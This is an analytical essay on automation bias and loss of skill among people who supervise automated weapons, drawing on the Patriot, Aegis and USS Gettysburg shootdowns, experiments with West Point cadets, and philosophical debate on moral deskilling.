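According to Hawley, Patriot training before 2003 concentrated on getting crews certified for duty. The army's board of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that operators trained this way, like the software, can handle only the situations someone anticipated. He recommends hands-on practice with difficult cases so that crews learn when they can trust the system and when to look more closely. He also wants operators to stay in the job long enough to become proficient, which the army's usual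 personnel practices prevent.

Hawley argues that if a crew lacks this expertise, the system is in effect fully automated even though someone is at the controls. He admits he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. He doesn't oppose automation, since a large missile attack would overwhelm people without it, and a crew that trusts the system too little could also fail.

Hawley mostly describes never-skilling. The army cut training and experience, so many operators in 2003 had probably never acquired the judgment they needed. He also warns that operators may lose proficiency through lack of hands-on practice, but his example is airline pilots. His warning about deskilling is therefore not independent evidence from weapon crews.

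Hawley's account is personal and gives no test scores, and he has an interest in having been right. But he wrote his warning 11 years before the shootdowns, and one of the army's lead investigators told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. A prediction is better evidence than an explanation constructed afterwards. Hawley says specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will occur but are very poor at predicting how many or when.

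### What the army changed

The first change came during the war, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes by taking Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so it is unknown how much damage the restriction would have allowed.

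The army later added more oversight of decisions to fire. Its training began to include incidents like those in Iraq, and instructors now encourage trainees to question the system's classifications and show them how. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the army accepts that the system can be wrong. But when he wrote in 2017, training was not much longer, the army had not adopted the new training methods that specialists recommended, and operators still moved on before they became proficient.

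Hawley does not report measuring whether these changes improved crews' judgment. His closest evidence is that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. This suggests the problem persisted, but without error counts from before and after the changes, it can't show whether they helped.

### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from ships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Both systems can identify objects on radar, pick out threats and fire without human input, and a person can halt the engagement in both.

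The Army and Navy expect different things of their crews. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to investigate a contact that didn't reply.

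The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because under the same manual the crew had to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. The Patriot crew made a similar assumption about the Tornado. The study also doesn't report how often each system faced such decisions, so it can't show which service's approach is safer.

Giving people more control did not prevent the worst of these accidents. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck another US warship, the Stark. Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

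Researchers interpret the crew's mistake differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say that the crew rejected the information from Aegis, and use this to illustrate the dangers of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. These explanations call for different ways of preventing such mistakes, because people who distrust a reliable machine need evidence that it works, while people who misread it under stress need clearer displays or more realistic practice.

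### The Gettysburg

A more recent shootdown involved many of the same problems. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which covers the Navy's investigation, reports that sailors on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. They also wrongly believed that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft were working, so the missing signals made the two jets look less like friendly aircraft. The battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a halt after the first report of the engagement.

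The investigators concluded that the commanding officer was wrong to fire given all the information available to him, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They also found that the crew was not proficient enough. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too few chances to train with the rest of the carrier's group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

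Lack of practice contributed to this accident, but it arose mainly because the ships had been apart, not because a machine had taken over the work. The accident is therefore weak evidence that automation causes skill loss, but it does show that a crew can fail at supervision even in a service that expects people to make the decisions.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone. Neither that report nor the Navy's summary says whether crews have become better at identifying aircraft.

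### Experiments on targeting decisions

Accident inquiries study only cases that went wrong, but an experiment can compare people's decisions after good and bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simulated targeting task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. Part of the picture was often hidden.

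After most decisions, participants received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, but chose at random whether the advice was right. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, while those who knew more were better at judging when to follow it. The evidence about well-informed people is limited because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

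Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested lethal decisions more directly. People in their experiments decided whether to kill a simulated target, and a machine then disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their decision more often than not. The disagreement was unrelated to the target, so people whose first answers are usually right will tend to become less accurate by giving in to it.

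Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice from the AI (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
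| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The second row covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The last two rows combine AI and human advisers. (The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as its main text does, but the cadets' rate is well below the public's in both.)

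Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military and AI education may have made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation may be that the cadets were better at telling the aircraft apart, which gave them more reason to reject wrong advice. In practice rounds, the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of ability. In the same analysis, knowledge of and experience with AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which also counts against the education explanation.

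The cadets were more likely to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. The researchers count this in the cadets' favour, and it would be sensible if the description were true. But the advice was no more accurate in that condition, so the description made cadets easier to influence without giving them better information. The army put Patriot crews in a similar position by teaching them to trust a system that was less reliable than they thought.

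The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading. It seems to be a share of all the easier trials with an AI adviser, because the analysis includes 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for cadets, and the design would produce about 1,560 and 524 such trials in total. Only about half of those trials would have had correct advice, so participants would have had to reject roughly 90% of the correct advice to reach 45%. More likely, the count includes people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them. If so, the study provides little evidence about algorithm aversion.

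Another limitation is that the experiment tested whether people follow a wrong recommendation, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning. This is especially relevant to automatic weapons because the most dangerous mistake a supervisor can make in Patriot's automatic mode is to do nothing while the system fires at a friendly aircraft.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow that measured attitudes rather than performance. Military participants in those surveys were open to AI but cautious about how the armed forces should use it.

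### The missing measurement

None of these inquiries or experiments tested weapon supervisors' unassisted judgment before and after long exposure to automation. The cadets were not yet officers, and the inquiries examined crews only after something had gone wrong. They also didn't measure the moral judgment that Vallor expects supervisors to lose. Armed forces may have relevant unpublished results, since the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified.

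The army could run a basic test of skill loss by showing new Patriot operators recordings of radar contacts with the software's classifications hidden, and asking them to identify each contact and decide whether to fire. It could repeat the test with similar recordings after a year of automated operations. For comparison, a second group could spend that year using Patriot's manual identification mode.

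The recordings would need to include many friendly aircraft that look like missiles, because crews could score well on a test made up mostly of real attacks by firing every time. The army already has places to run such a test. One trial of Patriot software with its users ran from May 2012 to January 2013 at White Sands Missile Range, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office.

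## What carries over from cockpit and clinic to weapon supervision

Until armed forces publish tests of this kind, forecasts about weapon supervisors have to rely on evidence from pilots and doctors. The accuracy of those forecasts depends on why pilots and doctors lost skills, and on whether weapon crews work under similar conditions.

### The cases side by side

The fifth column describes skill with the aid switched off, wherever researchers measured it.

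| Case | What the machine took over | Practice that remained | Feedback | What happened to the skill | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand flying on long-haul routes | Steering and speed control for most of the flight | Two or three landings a month | Immediate, from the instruments | Precision fell, but most pilots stayed within licence limits | Moderate: two studies agree, a smaller one doesn't, and none followed the same pilots over time |
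| Navigating without the flight computer | Calculating and tracking the route | Almost none | Little, until the aircraft was in the wrong place | Pilots could still work the radios but lost track of the flight | Limited: 16 pilots, tested once |
| Managing flight-deck modes | Nothing: automation created this task | Daily for common modes, almost none for rare ones | Good for common modes, poor for rare ones | Grew for common modes, stayed weak for rare ones | Moderate: simulator tests and several accidents |
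| Colonoscopy by experienced doctors | Spotting polyps in view of the camera | Nearly half of examinations in Poland | Laboratory results on growths found, nothing on growths missed | Fell in Poland, no clear fall in Japan or Norway | Conflicting: no study had a control group of doctors |
| Learning colonoscopy with AI | Spotting polyps during training | The rest of the search | The same | New doctors reached the normal standard | Weak: six doctors |
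| Reading X-rays and skin images | Suggesting a diagnosis | Doctors still looked at the images | Often slow or missing | Not measured, though wrong advice misled many doctors | Strong on how people use advice, none on lost skill |
| AI tutor for simulated brain surgery | Teaching | The whole operation | Immediate | Grew within the session | Good for short-term learning, none on whether it lasts |
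| Robotic surgery | Nothing by itself: one manual method replaced another | Fewer open operations | Mostly immediate | Robotic skill grew slowly, and loss of open skill is only inferred | Good on lost practice, weak on lost skill |
| Patriot missile crews | Classifying targets and, in automatic mode, firing | Drills against expected attacks | Rare | Crews were poor at judging when to doubt the system, probably because they had never learned to | Weak: inquiries into a few accidents |

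Long-haul pilots leave nearly all their flying to the autopilot, yet after decades of this most could still fly an acceptable approach by hand. The amount of automation is therefore a poor predictor of how much skill people lose, and feedback seems to be a better one. A pilot who flies by hand twice a month sees each error immediately on his instruments, but they don't show him when he has lost track of the next step in a descent. Pilots also learned the automation modes they encountered often and could see working, but not the others.

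This pattern may reflect the kind of skill rather than feedback, because the skills in the table with quick feedback are mostly physical and those without it are mostly mental. The Polish doctors also fit the pattern badly, because their detection rate fell while they were still doing much of their work unaided.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the role of human judgment, describes the field evidence for deskilling by AI as one contested study of colonoscopy, "a template from aviation" and some small or correlational findings. It contrasts these with meta-analyses of earlier technologies that point the other way. The Japanese and Norwegian results support this sceptical view of the evidence. It seems reasonable to start by expecting weapon crews to lose a modest amount of skill, and to expect more only if their conditions are worse than those of pilots and doctors.

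### Where the jobs are alike

Like long-haul pilots, missile battery crews watch displays for hours while almost nothing happens, which people do badly. The events they watch for are also very rare. In Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition sorties. At that rate, a crew that watched 50 friendly flights a day would face such a case about once in 13 months, too rarely to learn from experience.

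When a crew has to act, it has little time. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the Asiana crew let 28 seconds pass between falling below the right speed and adding thrust. Medicine is a worse guide here, because a radiologist can usually look at a scan again.

Hidden modes have caused accidents in both aviation and weapon supervision, including the Asiana crash and Patriot's shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18. In both settings the machine is usually right, so the people watching it have good reason to trust it and few chances to find out when they shouldn't.

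Pilots, however, can usually check the automation against another source of information. The Asiana crew had the runway in full view, and most of the false readings shown to the 747 pilots disagreed with another instrument in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had a symbol on a screen, an unanswered radio query and almost no other information about what was in the air.

### Where weapon supervision differs

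Weapon crews may never learn whether a strike was right, and for skill this is the most important difference from aviation and medicine. An endoscopist gets a laboratory report on the growths she removes, but a weapon crew may get a late report, contradictory reports, or none. Some decisions have almost no visible outcome. Vallor discusses an algorithm, developed at West Point with army funding, that ranks members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to rank mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. An officer who approved one of its choices might wait years to learn whether the network had weakened, and still not know whether the strike was the reason. If feedback maintains skill, weapon crews are more likely to lose it than pilots or clinicians are.

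Air defence crews also have few real engagements to practise on, so they depend on exercises that contain only what somebody thought to include. This makes never-skilling more likely than deskilling, since a crew that has hardly ever fired at a real target has little of that skill to lose. Officers who approve targets nominated by software, by contrast, may make thousands of decisions but rarely find out whether they were right.

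Weapon supervisors face an enemy who looks for weaknesses, disguises what it can and changes its methods when they stop working, whereas a hazard such as ice in an airspeed probe doesn't adapt to the crew. A weapon system's good record is therefore a weaker guide to the next case than an autopilot's record is. For this reason, supervisors could do worse than pilots even if their skill had not declined. Frequent deception might keep a crew sharp, but only if the crew found out that it had been deceived.

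Missile crews also have more reason to avoid some mistakes than others. A pilot usually faces the same danger as the passengers, and a doctor wants the patient to recover. A missile crew that wrongly holds its fire may die, but one that wrongly kills strangers faces no immediate danger as a result and may never learn of the mistake. This probably makes crews more willing to approve a strike but no worse at telling targets apart. Crews do hear about mistaken strikes on friendly aircraft, because their own side investigates them, so the known errors may not be typical.

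Several other differences would hide a loss of skill more than cause one. Colonoscopy has the adenoma detection rate, an imperfect measure that still lets a hospital notice a decline. Weapon supervision has no agreed score, partly because people disagree about the right answers. *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (Biggar, 2023) argues that no fixed number of civilian deaths counts as proportionate, because the acceptable risk depends on the importance of the objective, the alternatives and the political consequences. Biggar, a theologian, concludes that programmers cannot build proportionality into a weapon as a number. The lack of a fixed number also means that an examiner cannot use one to grade a supervisor's judgment.

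Airlines test their pilots in simulators, usually every six to twelve months. None of the public accounts of Patriot or Aegis discussed earlier describes a regular test with the software's classifications hidden, so a crew's skills could decline for years before anyone noticed. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders, and perhaps for other units, to learn from whatever results exist. It could also bias the public record in either direction. Shootdowns of allies become news while the errors crews catch don't, which makes crews look worse than they are, but wrongful strikes on people who aren't allies may stay hidden, which would make them look better.

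Some weapons, however, do tasks faster than any human could, and supervisors have no skill at those tasks to lose. Vallor notes that the delay in a satellite link is already too long for a person to control combat between unmanned fighters. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make the same point about high-frequency trading, where nobody can step in quickly enough. In such cases, the person who needs skill is whoever decides beforehand where to switch the system on, in which mode and against what. Those decisions are slower, and people can practise them.

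Pilots and doctors are probably an optimistic guide to how weapon supervisors will perform when they have time to think, and they tell us very little about decisions that a machine makes in a second.

### From technical to moral judgment

In 2004 a US Army sniper team on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan saw a girl of five or six approach with some goats. She was scouting for Taliban fighters, which technically made her a lawful target. Paul Scharre, a member of the team, later wrote that nobody mentioned shooting her as an option when they discussed the mission afterwards. Hovd uses the episode to introduce the ability that automation might take away. Wood and Rebera give the example of an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sun. A targeting system may correctly identify him as a combatant but miss the reason a person might hesitate to shoot him.

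**Can moral skill fade?**

If noticing such things is a skill like any other, it should fade without use. If Macnamara and colleagues are right about mentally demanding skills, it should also fade faster than hand control. *Learning to be Moral* supports treating it as a skill, arguing that a moral person's knowledge is mainly know-how and develops in practice. But Vallor's own argument is mostly about how people acquire moral skill. It gives good reason to worry about recruits who start out as supervisors, and weaker reason to think veterans will lose the skill they already have.

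The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a reason to doubt that moral knowledge fades at all. In 1958 he pointed out that it sounds ridiculous to say "I did learn the difference between right and wrong, but I have forgotten it", although people forget many other important things. *Remembering what is right* (Doyle, 2020) reconstructs his explanation as follows. Moral knowledge necessarily comes with some motivation to act on it, and a person who loses that motivation has stopped caring rather than forgotten. So nobody can lose moral knowledge just by forgetting, the way they might get rusty in Latin. Thomas Aquinas had similarly held that forgetfulness does not directly take away practical wisdom, but the passions can corrupt it.

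Doyle thinks Ryle went too far. A person can forget a moral truth, such as that some act is wrong, like any other fact. But Doyle thinks that merely believing such a truth, without being moved to act, falls short of what we ordinarily mean by moral knowledge. McGrath (2019), in *Moral Knowledge*, argues that people can lose moral knowledge in the same ways as other knowledge, including by forgetting it.

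Even if Ryle is right, his argument covers only part of what a weapon supervisor needs. She is unlikely to forget that killing civilians is wrong, but she may lose, or never learn, the ability to see that the crowd on her screen is a wedding party. Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* that practical wisdom cannot be forgotten, but also that it requires knowledge of particulars, which comes only with experience. That is why, he says, a young person can be a good mathematician but not practically wise. In his example, someone who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light is less likely to produce health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome.

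**Ceasing to care**

Aquinas's remark about corruption suggests another way to lose moral judgment. Güneysu describes one such way, using H. C. Kelman's 1973 analysis of how people come to take part in officially sanctioned massacres. Kelman identified three causes: authorisation, which relieves people of the need to choose; routinisation, which turns killing into procedure; and dehumanisation, which strips victims of their identity. Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to encourage all three. Operators would follow a successful machine as they would a veteran, handle its decisions as routine and see the dead as numbers.

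A supervisor could stop bothering to look without losing the ability to recognise a wedding. This would need a different remedy from skill loss, because practice cases can train someone to recognise things but may do little for someone who has stopped caring.

Feeling less responsible is also different from losing skill. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on how restrictive AI support affects overseers' judgments of moral responsibility. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, sometimes leaving only one. An overseer with one option left might reasonably deny responsibility for the result without having lost any ability to judge it.

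Güneysu's main evidence comes from Gaza. He quotes a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target nominated by a system called Lavender, just to make sure the target was male. Güneysu sees early signs of moral deskilling among Israeli troops. But according to the same report, the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check the reasons behind them. Quick approvals could therefore reflect policy as easily as lost judgment. Güneysu also blames the army's culture, its rules of engagement and the imbalance between the two sides, and says researchers still need to establish how much the software contributed.

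Güneysu's other case is the US "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, in which drone crews attacked people whose behaviour resembled that of terrorists. Several people, sometimes in different places, watched the video before a pilot fired, yet the strikes hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings. He infers that systems with less human involvement will do worse. But the human judgment may not have been very good to begin with, and the strikes can't show that automation made it worse.

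**Is deskilling the right concept?**

Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, agree that the question is important but doubt that deskilling is the right concept for answering it. They also object that the debate confuses "the warrior" with "the soldier" and relies on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons. The objection about speculation is weaker against worries about Patriot or Lavender, because armed forces have already used both.

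Güneysu replies that deskilling is so well documented in civilian work that one should expect it in armed forces too. He cites a study of how new technology fragmented and deskilled nursing. But the civilian evidence mostly concerns technical skill, and even there it is mixed. It does not show that pilots or doctors became worse at judging what is right. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling still consists mainly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews. Guha and Galliott's charge of speculation therefore still holds for moral judgment.

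Biggar thinks remote operators will be "differently skilled, not de-skilled". A drone pilot who is safe from harm needs less physical courage, but fear and anger are less likely to distort her judgment, and she gains prudence by making many decisions. Güneysu answers that a different set of skills can still be a lesser one. Biggar's pilots still decide whom to strike, so his argument supports fighting at a distance better than it supports approving a machine's choices. Making many decisions teaches prudence only if the pilot finds out how they turned out.

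Practice might even do harm. *A Taste of Armageddon* (Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, 2024) treats moral injury, the lasting damage that taking part in killing can do to a soldier, as a deterioration of character. If that is right, deciding to kill can weaken the character that Vallor expects such decisions to build. Autonomous weapons could in principle spare soldiers some moral injury.

**A loss in the institution**

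Hovd keeps the concept of moral deskilling but looks for the loss outside battle. He argues that military courage or restraint is ordinary courage or restraint applied to war, so people don't need battle to acquire it. If they did, most modern soldiers would see too little combat to acquire it, and civilians in Congress couldn't judge how the army behaves.

Hovd also points to Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd suggests that a person with this background could supervise autonomous weapons well. But one biography can't show where Thompson's judgment came from, and he also had military experience and was there to see what was happening.

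Hovd does accept that a decent person in a new role must learn to understand the situation in front of her. This brings his view closer to Vallor's than it may seem, because a supervisor who can't tell what is on her screen can't use the restraint she brought to the job. Part of her moral judgment depends on technical skill, and that part will probably fade or fail to develop along with the skill.

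Hovd worries most about skill loss at the level of the institution. He compares it to basketball, where a rule change can make a star player ordinary even though the player hasn't changed. The NBA twice widened the lane in front of the basket, which reduced the power of its tallest stars. Autonomous weapons could change the rules for armed forces by making attacks so cheap that they become far more numerous. An official may correctly judge each drone strike to be precise and proportionate, and still miss what years of strikes do to the people living under the drones. Hovd therefore expects moral deskilling among leaders more than among operators.

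Vallor similarly says that legalistic templates and decision trees could deskill soldiers without any new machines. The Patriot inquiries fit this view, since many of the causes they found were at organizational levels above the crew. If Hovd is right, tests of individual operators would miss much of the problem.

### Predictions for four skills

The predictions below apply to crews who mostly work with the automation on, rarely learn the outcomes and have time to think before they act. "Measured" means researchers have tested the prediction in simulated weapon decisions. "Extrapolated" means the evidence comes from pilots, doctors or other civilians. "Speculative" means nobody has measured the effect in any field well enough to support a forecast.

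**Recognising targets.** Some people will drop a correct identification when a machine disagrees, an effect measured in cadets and civilians rather than working crews. The remaining predictions are extrapolations. Recruits who always see the machine's label first, and seldom learn whether it was right, will be poor at identifying targets alone. This prediction rests mainly on research on learning outside medicine. Experienced operators will lose little skill in the first year, but confidence in this is low because the colonoscopy studies disagree. Based on evidence from hand flying, they should keep most of the skill for much longer if they regularly identify some contacts before seeing the label and then learn the answer.

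**Diagnosing faults.** Crews will notice faults more often than they diagnose them, unless they practise with unfamiliar, unannounced faults (extrapolated from the 747 pilots). They will do worst when a warning system has failed silently, as the Tornado's identification equipment had. Crews who had never used much automation would have the same difficulties, so poor diagnosis alone would not be evidence of deskilling. Enemy deception should make diagnosis harder still, but how much harder is speculative.

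**Managing modes.** Crews will become good at the modes they use every week, probably within months, but remain poor at rare combinations. This prediction is extrapolated from pilots, with one military example, the shootdown of the US Navy F/A-18. If a software update changes a rare mode, an experienced crew could go on believing that it works the old way, and nothing in an ordinary shift would correct them. Exercises built around rare modes and combinations would therefore help more than additional years in the job.

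**Judging whether to engage.** Supervisors will keep their general moral commitments but become quicker to approve engagements, and those who never made such decisions themselves will overlook more reasons to hold back (speculative). In a related pattern, radiologists rejected fewer of an AI's findings over time, but they may have learned that it was usually right.

Wood and Rebera propose a rule that might slow such a decline. They treat judgment as a resource that runs down over the day, and would let a commander delegate to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out. If she delegates and still has plenty left at the end of the day, she has delegated too much. The rule would keep people making decisions, but a commander who plans to use nearly all of her judgment has little in reserve for a surprise. She also has to estimate her own limits, and pilots were poor at rating their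 own flying.

They admit they have no sure way to protect a narrow skill that commanders always delegate first, because it makes sense to hand over whatever frees the most judgment. They hope for reskilling, in which people gain in judgment and character what they lose in technique. Evidence from aviation gives this hope a little support. When pilots in *Thoughts in Flight* used more automation, they spent much of the freed attention on planning ahead.

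Training might also help directly. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies of structured exercises for people who oversee AI, and reports more engagement and better moral reasoning among participants. Pilot studies can show that such exercises are practical, but not that they improve decisions made under pressure months later.

### A year of approvals without outcomes

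Suppose software nominates ten targets a day, 250 days a year, and a crew approves or rejects each one. Nobody tells the crew what happened afterwards. If the crew spends 20 seconds on each target, the time Abraham reported for Lavender, the year's 2,500 decisions take about 14 hours.

Suppose 5% of the nominations are wrong, or 125 a year. At first, the crew catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 4% of the good ones. By the end of the year, it catches only 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 1% of the good ones. These invented figures illustrate what a headquarters would see.

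| Per 2,500 nominations | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations caught | 75 | 25 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 50 | 100 |
| Good nominations rejected | 95 | 24 |
| Share of all nominations rejected | 6.8% | 2.0% |

The number of wrongful approvals has doubled, but headquarters can see only that rejections have fallen from about 7% to 2%. It would see something similar if the software had improved or the crew had learned when to trust the software. Headquarters may well be pleased, because more good targets are approved and there are fewer arguments.

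How likely this is depends on the crew. Veterans who used to choose targets themselves could probably still recognise most of the errors. For them, a fall this steep would more likely come from reduced effort, and feedback might reverse it quickly (extrapolated). Recruits might never reach 60%, and would then need training rather than a reminder to pay attention (extrapolated). Neither group would have learned much about how the software fails, because nobody told them when it had. A year of this might also dull their concern for the people on the list (speculative).

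The headquarters could check whether the crew has become worse at catching wrong nominations by mixing in old cases with known answers, with safeguards to keep those cases from reaching a weapon. If the crew caught 15 of 25 wrong test cases in its first month and 5 of 25 in its last, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time. To learn whether approving nominations had caused the decline, the headquarters would also need to test several crews who had spent the year selecting targets by hand. Telling crews the answers afterwards would give them the feedback they lack, but it would make it harder to measure how their skill changes without feedback.

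Test cases work only for questions with a known answer, such as whether a man on the list was really a combatant. Examiners could not score a crew's decision to approve a strike on a combatant who was bathing until they agreed on whether it was a mistake.
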